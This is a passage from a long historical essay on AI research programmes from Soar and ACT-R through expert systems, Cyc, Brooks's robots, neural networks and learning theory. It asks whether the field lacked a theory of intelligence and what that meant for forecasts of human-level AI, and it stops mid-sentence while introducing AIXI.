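5. A learning process called chunking traces which facts that preference depended on, and stores a new rule. If the goal is one litre in the 3-litre jug, and that jug and a 5-litre jug hold three litres each, prefer pouring the small jug into the large one.

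The next time Soar reaches this state, the new rule applies and no impasse occurs. The rule also works for jugs of another colour, because the reasoning did not depend on colour, but it does not apply to a 7-litre jug. In *Soar* (1987), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom used the same machinery, with one mechanism for all learning, on a sliding-tile puzzle and on a task from a commercial expert system.

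Newell proposed Soar as a candidate unified theory of cognition in his 1990 book. He applied it to how quickly people press the right key, how they type, and how they solve syllogisms and arithmetic puzzles. Chunking also offered an explanation of a regularity in how people improve with practice. The time *T* that a task takes on the *N*th attempt is roughly

*T* = *B* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *B* is the time on the first attempt. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time. Small patterns recur often, so people learn them early. Larger patterns save more time but recur less often, so improvement slows down. *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a page on the theory's principles, gives the rate of learning as about one chunk every two seconds.

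These claims are testable, but the architecture as a whole was harder to test. Newell had seen the difficulty in 1973, when he wrote that almost any method can be programmed within almost any control structure. If a Soar model matches an experiment, the match may be due to the architecture or to the rules the modeller wrote for that experiment. Newell hoped to separate the two by measuring timing and memory demands over enough different tasks. The psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice objected in 1995 that it was hard to tell which parts of Soar were claims about people and which were programming details. The central claim, that all thought is search in a problem space, was the hardest to refute because a modeller can describe nearly any behaviour that way.

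In his 1973 paper, Newell named 1992, when he expected to retire, as a date by which psychologists might have found the essential structure of the mind. He worked on Soar until he died in 1992, as Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts. Laird carried on, and his *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) still describes Soar as an attempt at a unified theory. But Soar began with one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning. Its builders have since added separate memories for facts and for past events, reinforcement learning and a system for mental images, and in doing so they gave up the uniformity that had made the theory bold.

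*Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) points out that Soar programs have no general knowledge of the world, and reports no published progress on this after Laird acknowledged it in 2012. This problem matters more for forecasts, because even with a perfect account of the architecture, forecasters could not tell how much knowledge a machine needs or how long people would take to supply it. *NL2GenSym* is an attempt to have language models write Soar's rules.

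### ACT-R and the Standard Model of the Mind

Soar's main rival is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon, Newell's own university. Its rules can see only what is in a few small buffers, whereas Soar's working memory has no size limit, as Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R also makes more exact predictions about memory. If someone has used a fact several times, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each use, its basic activation is

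*A* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + …),

where *d* is usually 0.5. Higher activation means faster recall. For a fact used only once, the standard equations predict that recall takes twice as long when the time since that use is four times as long. An experimenter can check this, although other parameters leave a modeller some room to adjust the fit.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere (who had worked on ACT-R) and Rosenbloom proposed a "Standard Model of the Mind", named after the standard model of particle physics. They argued that four decades of work on different architectures had converged on shared assumptions about memory, processing and learning. Its proponents now call it the Common Model of Cognition.

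*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) welcomes a unifying framework but rejects the comparison with physics. Psychology has no obvious counterpart of the symmetry laws that make the physicists' model predictive, and researchers may not even agree on which elements to include. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether the evidence for convergence is good enough. There is some reason to doubt it. Laird and Rosenbloom were both Newell's students, Soar and ACT-R were developed largely at the same university, and people with so much shared training may converge on a mistake. But researchers have used brain scans to compare the model's arrangement of parts with rival ones, so its claims are open to some testing. A different group has since offered Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology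 experiments, as a step towards a unified theory.

### Neats and scruffies

Minsky shared Newell's dislike of piecemeal theories. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he called most theories in AI and psychology too minute, local and unstructured to explain common sense. But he did not think the solution was one set of mechanisms. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he argued that a mind is a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent, and that its power comes from their variety, not from any single principle.

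In Minsky's account, a child stacking blocks has an agent called Builder, which only calls on other agents to start a tower, add a block and decide when to stop. The agent that adds a block calls on others to find one, pick it up and put it in place. No agent in the chain understands towers. Other agents work toward eating, sleeping or knocking the tower down, and what the child does depends on which agents prevail.

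If Minsky was right, the single theory of intelligence that researchers were looking for does not exist. Deep learning is some evidence against him, because one training procedure can now give a single network a very wide range of skills. But the network it produces may contain many specialised mechanisms that resemble Minsky's agents more than Newell's architecture.

People in AI called the two camps "neats" and "scruffies", names usually credited to the language researcher Roger Schank. Neats such as McCarthy wanted formal theories, usually in logic, whose properties they could prove. Scruffies such as Minsky and Schank built programs out of whatever seemed to work, and expected the mind to be a similar patchwork. Newell fit neither camp well, because he wanted a single theory but expected to find it by writing and running programs.

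Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, ranked the field's standards by what they called the transitivity of scorn, in which each group looked down on everyone below it. The top group accepted only programs proved correct. The next group required good software engineering, and the one after that required an adequate logical or linguistic theory, and so on down to people who were content with a working demonstration for a conference paper.

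### Whether Kuhn's scheme fits AI

Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks asked whether AI was a science in Kuhn's sense. They found some signs of routine science, since companies were producing simple expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They also found signs of crisis. In Kuhn's account, a crisis often begins when observations contradict a theory, but AI's crisis came from doubts about its foundations. Partridge and Wilks took the lack of contradicting observations as a sign that AI might be engineering rather than science.

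Partridge and Wilks thought AI's natural method was to run a program, understand what it did, debug it, edit it and run it again. Software engineers wanted programmers to specify a problem completely before solving it. Partridge and Wilks replied that nobody can do this for ordinary language, because speakers can produce meaningful sentences outside any set a theorist describes. On this view, programmers could build an adequate program without the specification that Deutsch later demanded. The two conceded that nobody yet had a disciplined way of doing so that produced reliable software.

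*What kind of field is AI?* (Bundy, 1990) gave more direct evidence that the field lacked shared standards. Alan Bundy had chaired the programme of a major AI conference, where the referees of more than half of the papers disagreed about whether to accept them. Referees disagree in mature sciences too, but Bundy noticed that those who were harsher than their colleagues on one paper were more lenient on another, so they were applying different criteria and not just different levels of strictness. He also complained that programs often worked only on the examples in the published paper, and that few researchers built on each other's work. These complaints contradict Newell's belief that AI was accumulating results.

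Bundy's solution was to separate the study of real minds, the building of products, and a "basic AI" that would invent techniques and investigate their properties. Roger Needham compared AI to chemical engineering and wanted its practitioners to stop worrying about foundations, according to Partridge's summary in *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* (1990). Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, later used Kuhn's ideas to describe the move to machine learning as a paradigm shift. Those ideas probably fit that later period better than the 1980s, when researchers had several competing sets of standards and exemplary results.

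The lack of common standards also limited forecasting, because researchers who disagree about what counts as progress cannot plot it on a graph and extend the line. So forecasters of human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s had neither an agreed theory nor a good trend, and mostly had to rely on expert judgement.

### "Five to 500 years"

McCarthy made the date depend on discoveries that nobody had made. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he gave a range of five to 500 years and said that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He called for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first.

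McCarthy was already giving this range at the end of 1972, because he thought researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. One stroke of genius might be enough to bring human-level AI within a few years, or the field might need a long series of discoveries. He had been more confident in 1963, when, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

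A simple model shows why such a forecast has to be vague. Suppose human-level AI needs one new idea, and the chance of someone having it is the same every year. If the average wait is *m* years, the probability that nobody has had the idea after *t* years is

*P* = e^(−*t*/*m*).

If the average wait for the idea is 100 years, there is a 5 percent chance that it arrives within about 5 years and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than about 300. Even a forecaster who knew the average exactly would need a range that wide to be 90 percent sure. McCarthy did not know the average, and his range was only a little wider.

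If the field instead needs five ideas, one after another, with an average wait of 20 years for each, the total still averages 100 years. But the 90 percent range shrinks to about 40 to 180 years, because short and long waits partly cancel out. Needing more discoveries can therefore make the date easier to predict, as long as someone knows how many are needed, which McCarthy did not.

His forecast was still useful for deciding what to do. If a government believed the forecast, it would fund small groups with new ideas before a huge engineering project, and it would give more weight to new concepts than to better results from old methods.

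McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" gave no way to judge when human-level AI would arrive, or even whether the date was getting closer. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, after twenty years without one the average remaining wait is as long as it was at the start, and a forecaster can honestly repeat the same range each time someone asks. Nobody could prove the 1977 forecast too optimistic until 2477. It also assumes that breakthroughs are needed. If known methods and faster computers would have been enough, a government that followed McCarthy's advice would have delayed the engineering for no reason.

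McCarthy was more cautious than Simon, but he didn't say which parts of his range of five to 500 years were more likely. Someone who expects to wait five years should plan very differently from someone who expects to wait 500. The geometric midpoint of the range is 50 years, or 2027 counting from 1977, but nothing he said implies that this was his best guess.

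## 1980–2000: programmes that went ahead without a general theory

McCarthy had wanted theoretical breakthroughs to come before large projects, but in the 1980s companies and governments funded large projects without waiting for them. Some researchers tried to build intelligent machines from specialists' rules, or from millions of everyday facts typed in by hand. Others expected intelligence to come from layers of reflexes in a robot, or from networks that learn. None of them had a general theory of intelligence, and some thought that looking for one was a waste of time.

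### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The case for expert systems began with Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the figures for one compound. Geometry allowed nearly 43 million ways to arrange its atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to 15 million, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1.3 million. First principles of chemistry removed only another 16 percent. Specialists' rules for reading a second instrument then left a single candidate.

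Edward Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, and Douglas Lenat had written programs that made small discoveries in mathematics. They concluded that a program performs well mainly because it contains a great deal of knowledge about its task. Such knowledge could avoid the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained of, because a program that can rule out all but one candidate doesn't need to search. They did not believe in any "Maxwell's Equations of Thought", a few laws that would explain intelligence as James Clerk Maxwell's equations explain electricity and magnetism. They also proposed that intelligent behaviour requires no undiscovered method of reasoning.

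John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built the best-known commercial system, R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which assembled computers to order from a long list of parts. R1 took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the complete machine. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, explained that the program did not try out arrangements until one worked, but used its knowledge of the task to construct a single acceptable one. A simplified chain of rules might run like this:

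1. The order includes a disk drive but nothing to control it. If a drive has no controller, add one.
2. The controller needs a slot, and the main cabinet is full. If a part has no free slot, add another cabinet.
3. The new cabinet has no power supply. If a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

In forward chaining, each conclusion becomes a fact that can trigger another rule. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, chained backward. It started from a possible conclusion and looked for rules that would establish it, then for the facts those rules required.

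DEC began using R1 in 1980, with about 750 rules, which its staff had to keep correcting and extending as the company's products changed. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that many useful tasks were so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence. The same narrowness made expert systems fail badly outside those tasks. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine will still mill large parts but that small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program can't work this out if its builders left out everything about solid metal and holes. A skin disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Programmers could add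 a rule after each mistake, but they couldn't tell how many more mistakes to expect.

These failures discredited few forecasts of human-level AI because few had been made. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful narrow systems. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power.

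At a panel in 1984, some senior AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared if expectations stayed so high. They were reasoning from earlier disappointments, an outside view that required no theory of intelligence. Their forecast proved good three years later, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was the largest government effort based on similar ideas. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would apply logical rules in parallel. Its planners wanted machines that could make 100 million to a billion inferences a second, at least a hundred times as many as existing machines could make. They also hoped for applications such as a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

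By 1992 the ministry had spent about $400 million. Its researchers had built parallel machines that reached the lower end of the speed target, but they had not produced the planned translation system. Few companies wanted the hardware because ordinary workstations had become cheap and fast. The ministry gave the software away. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims. He was partly right, but the planners themselves had set the translation target. Since the machines were about as fast as planned, slow inference does not explain why the applications failed to appear.

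### Cyc

Lenat thought the way to fix brittleness was to write down what everybody knows. His earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had made interesting discoveries and then stopped making them. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) explained why: people mostly learn at the fringe of what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns slowly. He argued that if people typed in enough common sense, which he called priming the pump, the program could learn the rest by reading.

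Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. The staff read encyclopedia articles and looked for knowledge the writers had taken for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) includes the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To make the same inference, a program has to know that people live for one continuous stretch of time, that news of famous people travels, and that their enemies are especially likely to hear it.

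Lenat and colleagues planned to encode a desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles. They expected this to take 150 person-years over about a decade, at one paragraph per person per day. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that the rate would eventually fall to one entry for every ten articles. They said in advance that they would rethink the entire project if, after a few years, they could not represent one example of each of 400 kinds of article.

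In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames, each describing one concept, would significantly improve performance. They expected building it to take 200 person-years of labour over about a decade and cost $50 million. One calculation behind the number of frames multiplied 30,000 articles by 30 frames each, giving 900,000. Another, from Minsky, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour until they are 21, or about 800,000 in total. Both were guesses about how much a person knows, but Lenat's forecast depended on how much a program must know before it can teach itself, and he had no theory for calculating that.

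Cyc had about half a million entries by 1989. Lenat expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when the program would start to learn mostly on its own. The team then rewrote the system in a new language, and in 1995 it had about a million assertions, the separate statements that make up Cyc's knowledge. In 2001 Lenat predicted that it would have 100 million by 2007, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows.

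Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated in 1987 and four times the money, without adjusting for inflation. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat attributed the system's commercial launch partly to the "doneness of Cyc". One project was to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and justify each choice with a chain of logical reasoning. Such explanations are useful, but Cyc was still not learning by reading on its own, and in 2023 people were still checking each new assertion by hand.

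Liu concludes that Cyc failed, and by the standard Lenat set in 1989 it did. But R. V. Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine (*He Taught AI the Facts of Life*) that it produced many new ideas, including ways to represent context and to reason at scale. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for combining a system like Cyc with language models. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Cyc succeeded, because its makers never published results on standard benchmarks.

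A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) went further than Liu and thought Cyc's ideas were not coherent enough to support even a hypothesis about how to build such a system. This seems unfair, because Lenat had a hypothesis and even gave it a date. But he could keep changing how much knowledge would be enough. His targets rose from a million frames to 50 million entries and then 100 million assertions, and he finally declared Cyc more or less finished with far fewer.

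Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled out learning as an effective way to acquire initial knowledge. Language models have since picked up a great deal of common sense from text without any hand-built foundation, although they process far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Lenat may therefore have been right that a learner who knows little learns slowly, but he wrongly assumed that more text and faster machines could not make up for this.

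### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought researchers like Lenat should have started with perception and movement. He argued from evolution, which took more than three billion years to produce animals that could see and move around well, but only a few million more to get from apes to people who reason and talk. Brooks inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple for a creature that can already cope with the physical world. He gave no date for human-level AI, but his argument predicts the order in which machines should acquire abilities.

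Earlier robots had used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then moved. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. In 1986 Brooks published the subsumption architecture, which has no central model or planner. It connects sensors to motors through simple layers that all run at the same time:

- The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things. It treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, adds up the forces and drives in the resulting direction. If the force falls with the square of the distance, an obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away.
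- The middle layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading, adjusts it for the obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command.
- The top layer looks for distant places the robot could reach, and replaces the random headings with headings toward them.

Engineers could build and test the bottom layer before adding anything else. If an upper layer failed, the robot would still avoid the furniture.

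The results were impressive for such simple machinery. In 1989 Brooks described Genghis, a six-legged robot that could walk over rough ground and follow people, although no single component controlled its walk. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT and stored no information for more than a few seconds. Brooks co-founded iRobot in 1990, and its Roomba vacuum cleaner later brought behaviour-based robotics into millions of homes.

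But a robot that reacts only to what it senses cannot go back for a can it saw yesterday in another room. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much human activity concerns things that are absent, and that people need concepts to think about them. Designers also found each new layer harder to add, because it could interfere with all the layers below. In 1993 Brooks's group began building Cog, a robot with a humanlike head, arms and torso, hoping to go from insect-like behaviour to something closer to a person's. Cog could follow moving objects with its eyes and reach for them, but it never came close to a small child's understanding.

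Brooks was unusually open about this. In 2001 he listed possible reasons why robots and simulated creatures remained much less lifelike than animals. Researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, or their computers might be too slow. They might also be missing some basic idea about living things that nobody had yet imagined.

Brooks was right that perception and movement are hard, but wrong to predict that machines would master them before language. Machines without bodies learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled with housework.

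### Perceptrons and the return of neural networks

Brooks and his students designed every layer of their robots by hand. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had proposed in the late 1950s that a machine could learn its own settings from examples. His perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it adjusts the weights slightly. Mathematicians proved that this procedure will find weights that classify all the examples correctly, if such weights exist.

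The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

For some very simple problems, no suitable weights exist. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the rule that the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions:

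- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

If both weights are greater than *θ*, their sum is greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so the sum is greater than *θ* and breaks the last condition. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit in it can detect that at least one input is 1, and another can detect that both are. The output unit then fires when the first unit is active and the second is not.

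Minsky and Papert proved much broader limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that extra layers could overcome some of these limits, but nobody had a good way to train those layers, and they wrongly guessed that research on multilayer networks would lead nowhere. Muehlhauser cites the textbook view that funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing because of the book. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran has argued that this story is too simple, partly because researchers were already struggling to train larger networks.

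In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train the extra layers, called backpropagation, which others had worked out earlier. It replaces the perceptron's sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change to a weight makes a small change to the network's error *E*. The program works backward from the output, using calculus to find how much each weight *w* affects the error, and then changes the weight by

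Δ*w* = −*η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A network with an extra layer can learn XOR this way. But no theorem guaranteed that backpropagation would find good weights for harder problems, and when Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988, they doubted that it would work on a large scale.

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using their system on more than a tenth of American cheques. Even so, many researchers left neural networks in the 1990s for methods that had more mathematical support and often did better on the small datasets of the time.

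### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a different reason for doubting networks. They pointed out that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Symbolic theories explain this easily. If a thought has parts, as a sentence does, a mind that can combine the parts in one order can also combine them in the other.

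A network might instead have one unit for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated unit for "Mary loves John". An engineer could then build a network with only one of the two thoughts, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the theory that minds are such networks does not explain why people always have both. A defender could reply that the network's internal states have parts that it recombines according to their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would explain systematic thought only by implementing a symbol system, much as circuits implement a computer program.

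One good objection is that symbols do not guarantee systematic thought either, since a programmer can write a symbolic program with a rule for "John loves Mary" and no rule for "Mary loves John". Others denied that a network with structured states must be implementing a symbol system. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by operating directly on a compressed code for the whole sentence, without first extracting the words.

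Researchers later tested whether networks could recombine what they had learned. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were nearly perfect on new commands that resembled those in their training. But networks that had seen "jump" only by itself got commands like "jump twice" right about 1 percent of the time. In 2023 Lake and Baroni found that a fairly standard network that had practised on many small invented languages could match people on a similar task. It still failed completely on some sentences with more complex structures than those it had practised.

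Language models were also uneven. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time. This looks much like a model that can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. The comparison is imperfect, because the models usually got such reversals right when the fact was in the prompt, and people also find many things easier to recall in one direction.

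Two studies from 2025 help explain this mixed record. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that standard networks learned to combine familiar components in new ways as data and network size increased, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, they could read the separate components of the task from its internal activity with a linear formula. These networks thus learned to behave systematically with enough training, but their architecture alone did not ensure it.

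Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how language models complete abstract patterns, such as one in which the third item repeats the first. Some parts of the network turned the words into something like variables, others detected the pattern among the variables, and still others turned the answer back into a word. The models had acquired this mechanism in training, without anyone designing it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn can reasonably claim some support from the second of these results, since the models seem to handle abstract patterns by implementing something like symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated implementation as a detail of little interest to a theory of the mind. If ordinary training can produce something like symbols, engineers do not need to know how to design them, which makes a large difference to forecasts of AI progress.

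### Missing theory or missing resources

One way to test whether a programme lacked theory or resources is to keep its old idea and add the resources. Dan Cireşan and colleagues nearly did this in 2010, when they trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation, using graphics processors and many slightly distorted copies of the training images. Their error rate of 0.35 percent was a record on a standard test of handwritten digits. The networks of the 1990s had therefore mainly lacked computing power and data. A theory might still have helped, because it could have given funders reason to expect that larger networks would keep improving, and without one many people were too pessimistic.

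Cyc, by contrast, never began to teach itself, even though Lenat's team got far more labour and money than he had first asked for and computers became thousands of times faster. The program may need more knowledge than anyone has entered. But Lenat had no account of how a program learns from reading, so he could not tell whether more entries would ever be enough.

The failures of expert systems in unfamiliar situations are better explained by the lack of any account of how people work out what is relevant to a new problem than by a shortage of computing power or money. The systems ran well on the computers of the 1980s, and customers withdrew their money after the systems had disappointed them. Brooks's robots are harder to judge. Newer robots do much better with more data and computing power, but their builders train large networks instead of designing layers of reflexes, so nobody has tested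 whether those resources would have made his approach work.

Success did not necessarily require a theory, even where the lack of one explains a failure. Larger neural networks eventually overcame much of the brittleness that had defeated expert systems, and the people who trained them had no theory of relevance or common sense either. A theory would have been most useful to Lenat and the Fifth Generation's planners at the start, when it could have helped them foresee problems that they instead took a decade or more to discover by experiment.

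## 1985–2011: theories borrowed from statistics and decision theory

While Lenat's staff were entering common-sense knowledge into a computer, other researchers were bringing better mathematics to AI. They borrowed most of it from statisticians and economists, who had worked out how to learn from data and choose under uncertainty without studying how people do either. By the 1990s many AI papers contained rigorous theorems about ideal choices and guaranteed results, but the field still had no theory of how minds work.

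### Rational agents

In this literature an agent is anything that receives observations and acts. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *s*, *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U*(*s*) is its utility. Suppose a walker rates a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and any walk with an umbrella at 8. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7, so the walker should take it. Below 20 percent, the walker should leave it.

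The ideal is very demanding because it requires a complete and consistent ranking of preferences as well as probabilities (Doyle, *Bounded Rationality*, 1998). Judea Pearl made the probabilities more manageable in a 1988 book on networks of connected facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in over a billion ways, but if each depends directly on at most three others, a program needs at most 240 numbers to work out the probability of any combination.

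Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their 1995 textbook around rational agents, and a generation of students learned to see AI that way. A chess program and a delivery robot could now both be described as rational agents. But this description leaves open how an agent gets its probabilities or finds the best action. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that the agent view had brought some order to the field but was "only a framework".

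No real machine can always find the best action in a complicated world. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI had relied on perfect rationality since its beginnings, and that this impossible standard had opened a wide gap between theory and practice. I. J. Good, who forecast the ultraintelligent machine, had suggested that decisions should take into account the time and computation spent on thinking. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of academic reading notes, this also seems unrealistic, because an agent would have to manage its own thinking perfectly.

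Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. Suppose a letter reaches a sorting machine every second, and the machine loses any letter it has no time to read. A careful program takes three seconds per letter and misreads 1 percent, so it sorts about 20 letters a minute correctly. A hasty one takes one second and misreads 5 percent, so it sorts 57 correctly. The hasty program is better on this machine, but the careful one would be better on a machine three times as fast, where it would sort about 59 correctly and the hasty one would still sort 57.

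Some program can always meet the standard of bounded optimality, at least when the machine can run only finitely many programs. But the definition does not establish how capable the best program for a given computer would be or how long people would take to find it, and someone who wants to forecast human-level AI needs to know both.

### How many examples are enough

Learning theory came closer to giving numbers. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed that a program has learned a rule if it is probably approximately correct, meaning that it is very likely to have found a rule that is seldom wrong. Suppose the program chooses from a finite set *H* of possible rules, or hypotheses, and picks one that fits all its training examples. Let *ε* be the error rate we will tolerate on new cases and *δ* the risk we will tolerate of ending up with a worse rule. Then it is enough to have *m* examples, where

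*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

Here |*H*| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of cases. The chance that a bad hypothesis fits *m* independent examples is less than (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*).
2. There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−*εm*).
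3. Requiring this to be no more than *δ*, and solving for *m*, gives the bound.

For 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, with *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.86 and 4.61. Dividing their sum, 18.47, by 0.05 gives about 370 examples. With that many, one can be 99 percent sure that any rule that fits them all is wrong on at most 5 percent of new cases. Doubling the number of hypotheses would add only about 14 examples.

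A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so by the same calculation the network needs over 400 million examples. Hardly anyone in the 1990s had a labelled dataset close to that size.

Networks did not need that many examples either. By 1998 LeCun's group had a digit-reading network with about 60,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the bound works out to about 27 million examples. The group trained the network on 60,000 examples, and it misread fewer than 1 percent of new digits.

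This is consistent with the bound, which gives a number of examples that is enough, though a network may need fewer. The calculation allows for the worst possible data and for every setting of the weights, including settings that training would almost never reach. More refined classical bounds later failed on deep networks too. A forecaster who mistook the bound for a requirement would have been far too pessimistic about neural networks.

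The bound also requires a set of hypotheses chosen in advance. It assumes that one of them fits the training data and that new cases come from the same source as that data. Nobody knew which set contained a program that could hold a conversation, so nobody could use the bound to calculate how much data such a program would need.

### No free lunch

A learning method has to assume something about the world. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible patterns are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average on cases it has not seen. The next year, he and William Macready published a similar result about search methods. Both results are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

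For example, suppose an unknown rule assigns yes or no to each of four objects, and a learner has seen that the first three are yes. Two rules fit, one with yes for the last object and one with no. If both are equally likely, a learner who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will one who expects it to break.

The theorem shows that no method can be better than others without some assumption about which patterns are likely. It still allows for a program that beats people at everything people care about, because the world is not a random sample of all possible patterns, almost all of which are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

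The software engineer François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that the theorem shows general intelligence does not exist. That is true if "general" means good at every logically possible problem, but people don't have that kind of intelligence either. Since people evidently still learn a great deal from experience, the theorem gives no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late or never.

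### AIXI and universal intelligence

Hutter assumed that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives the first four numbers, followed by 58.

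In 2000 Hutter combined this preference with expected utility to define an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Its next action is

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)).

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The symbols mean the following:

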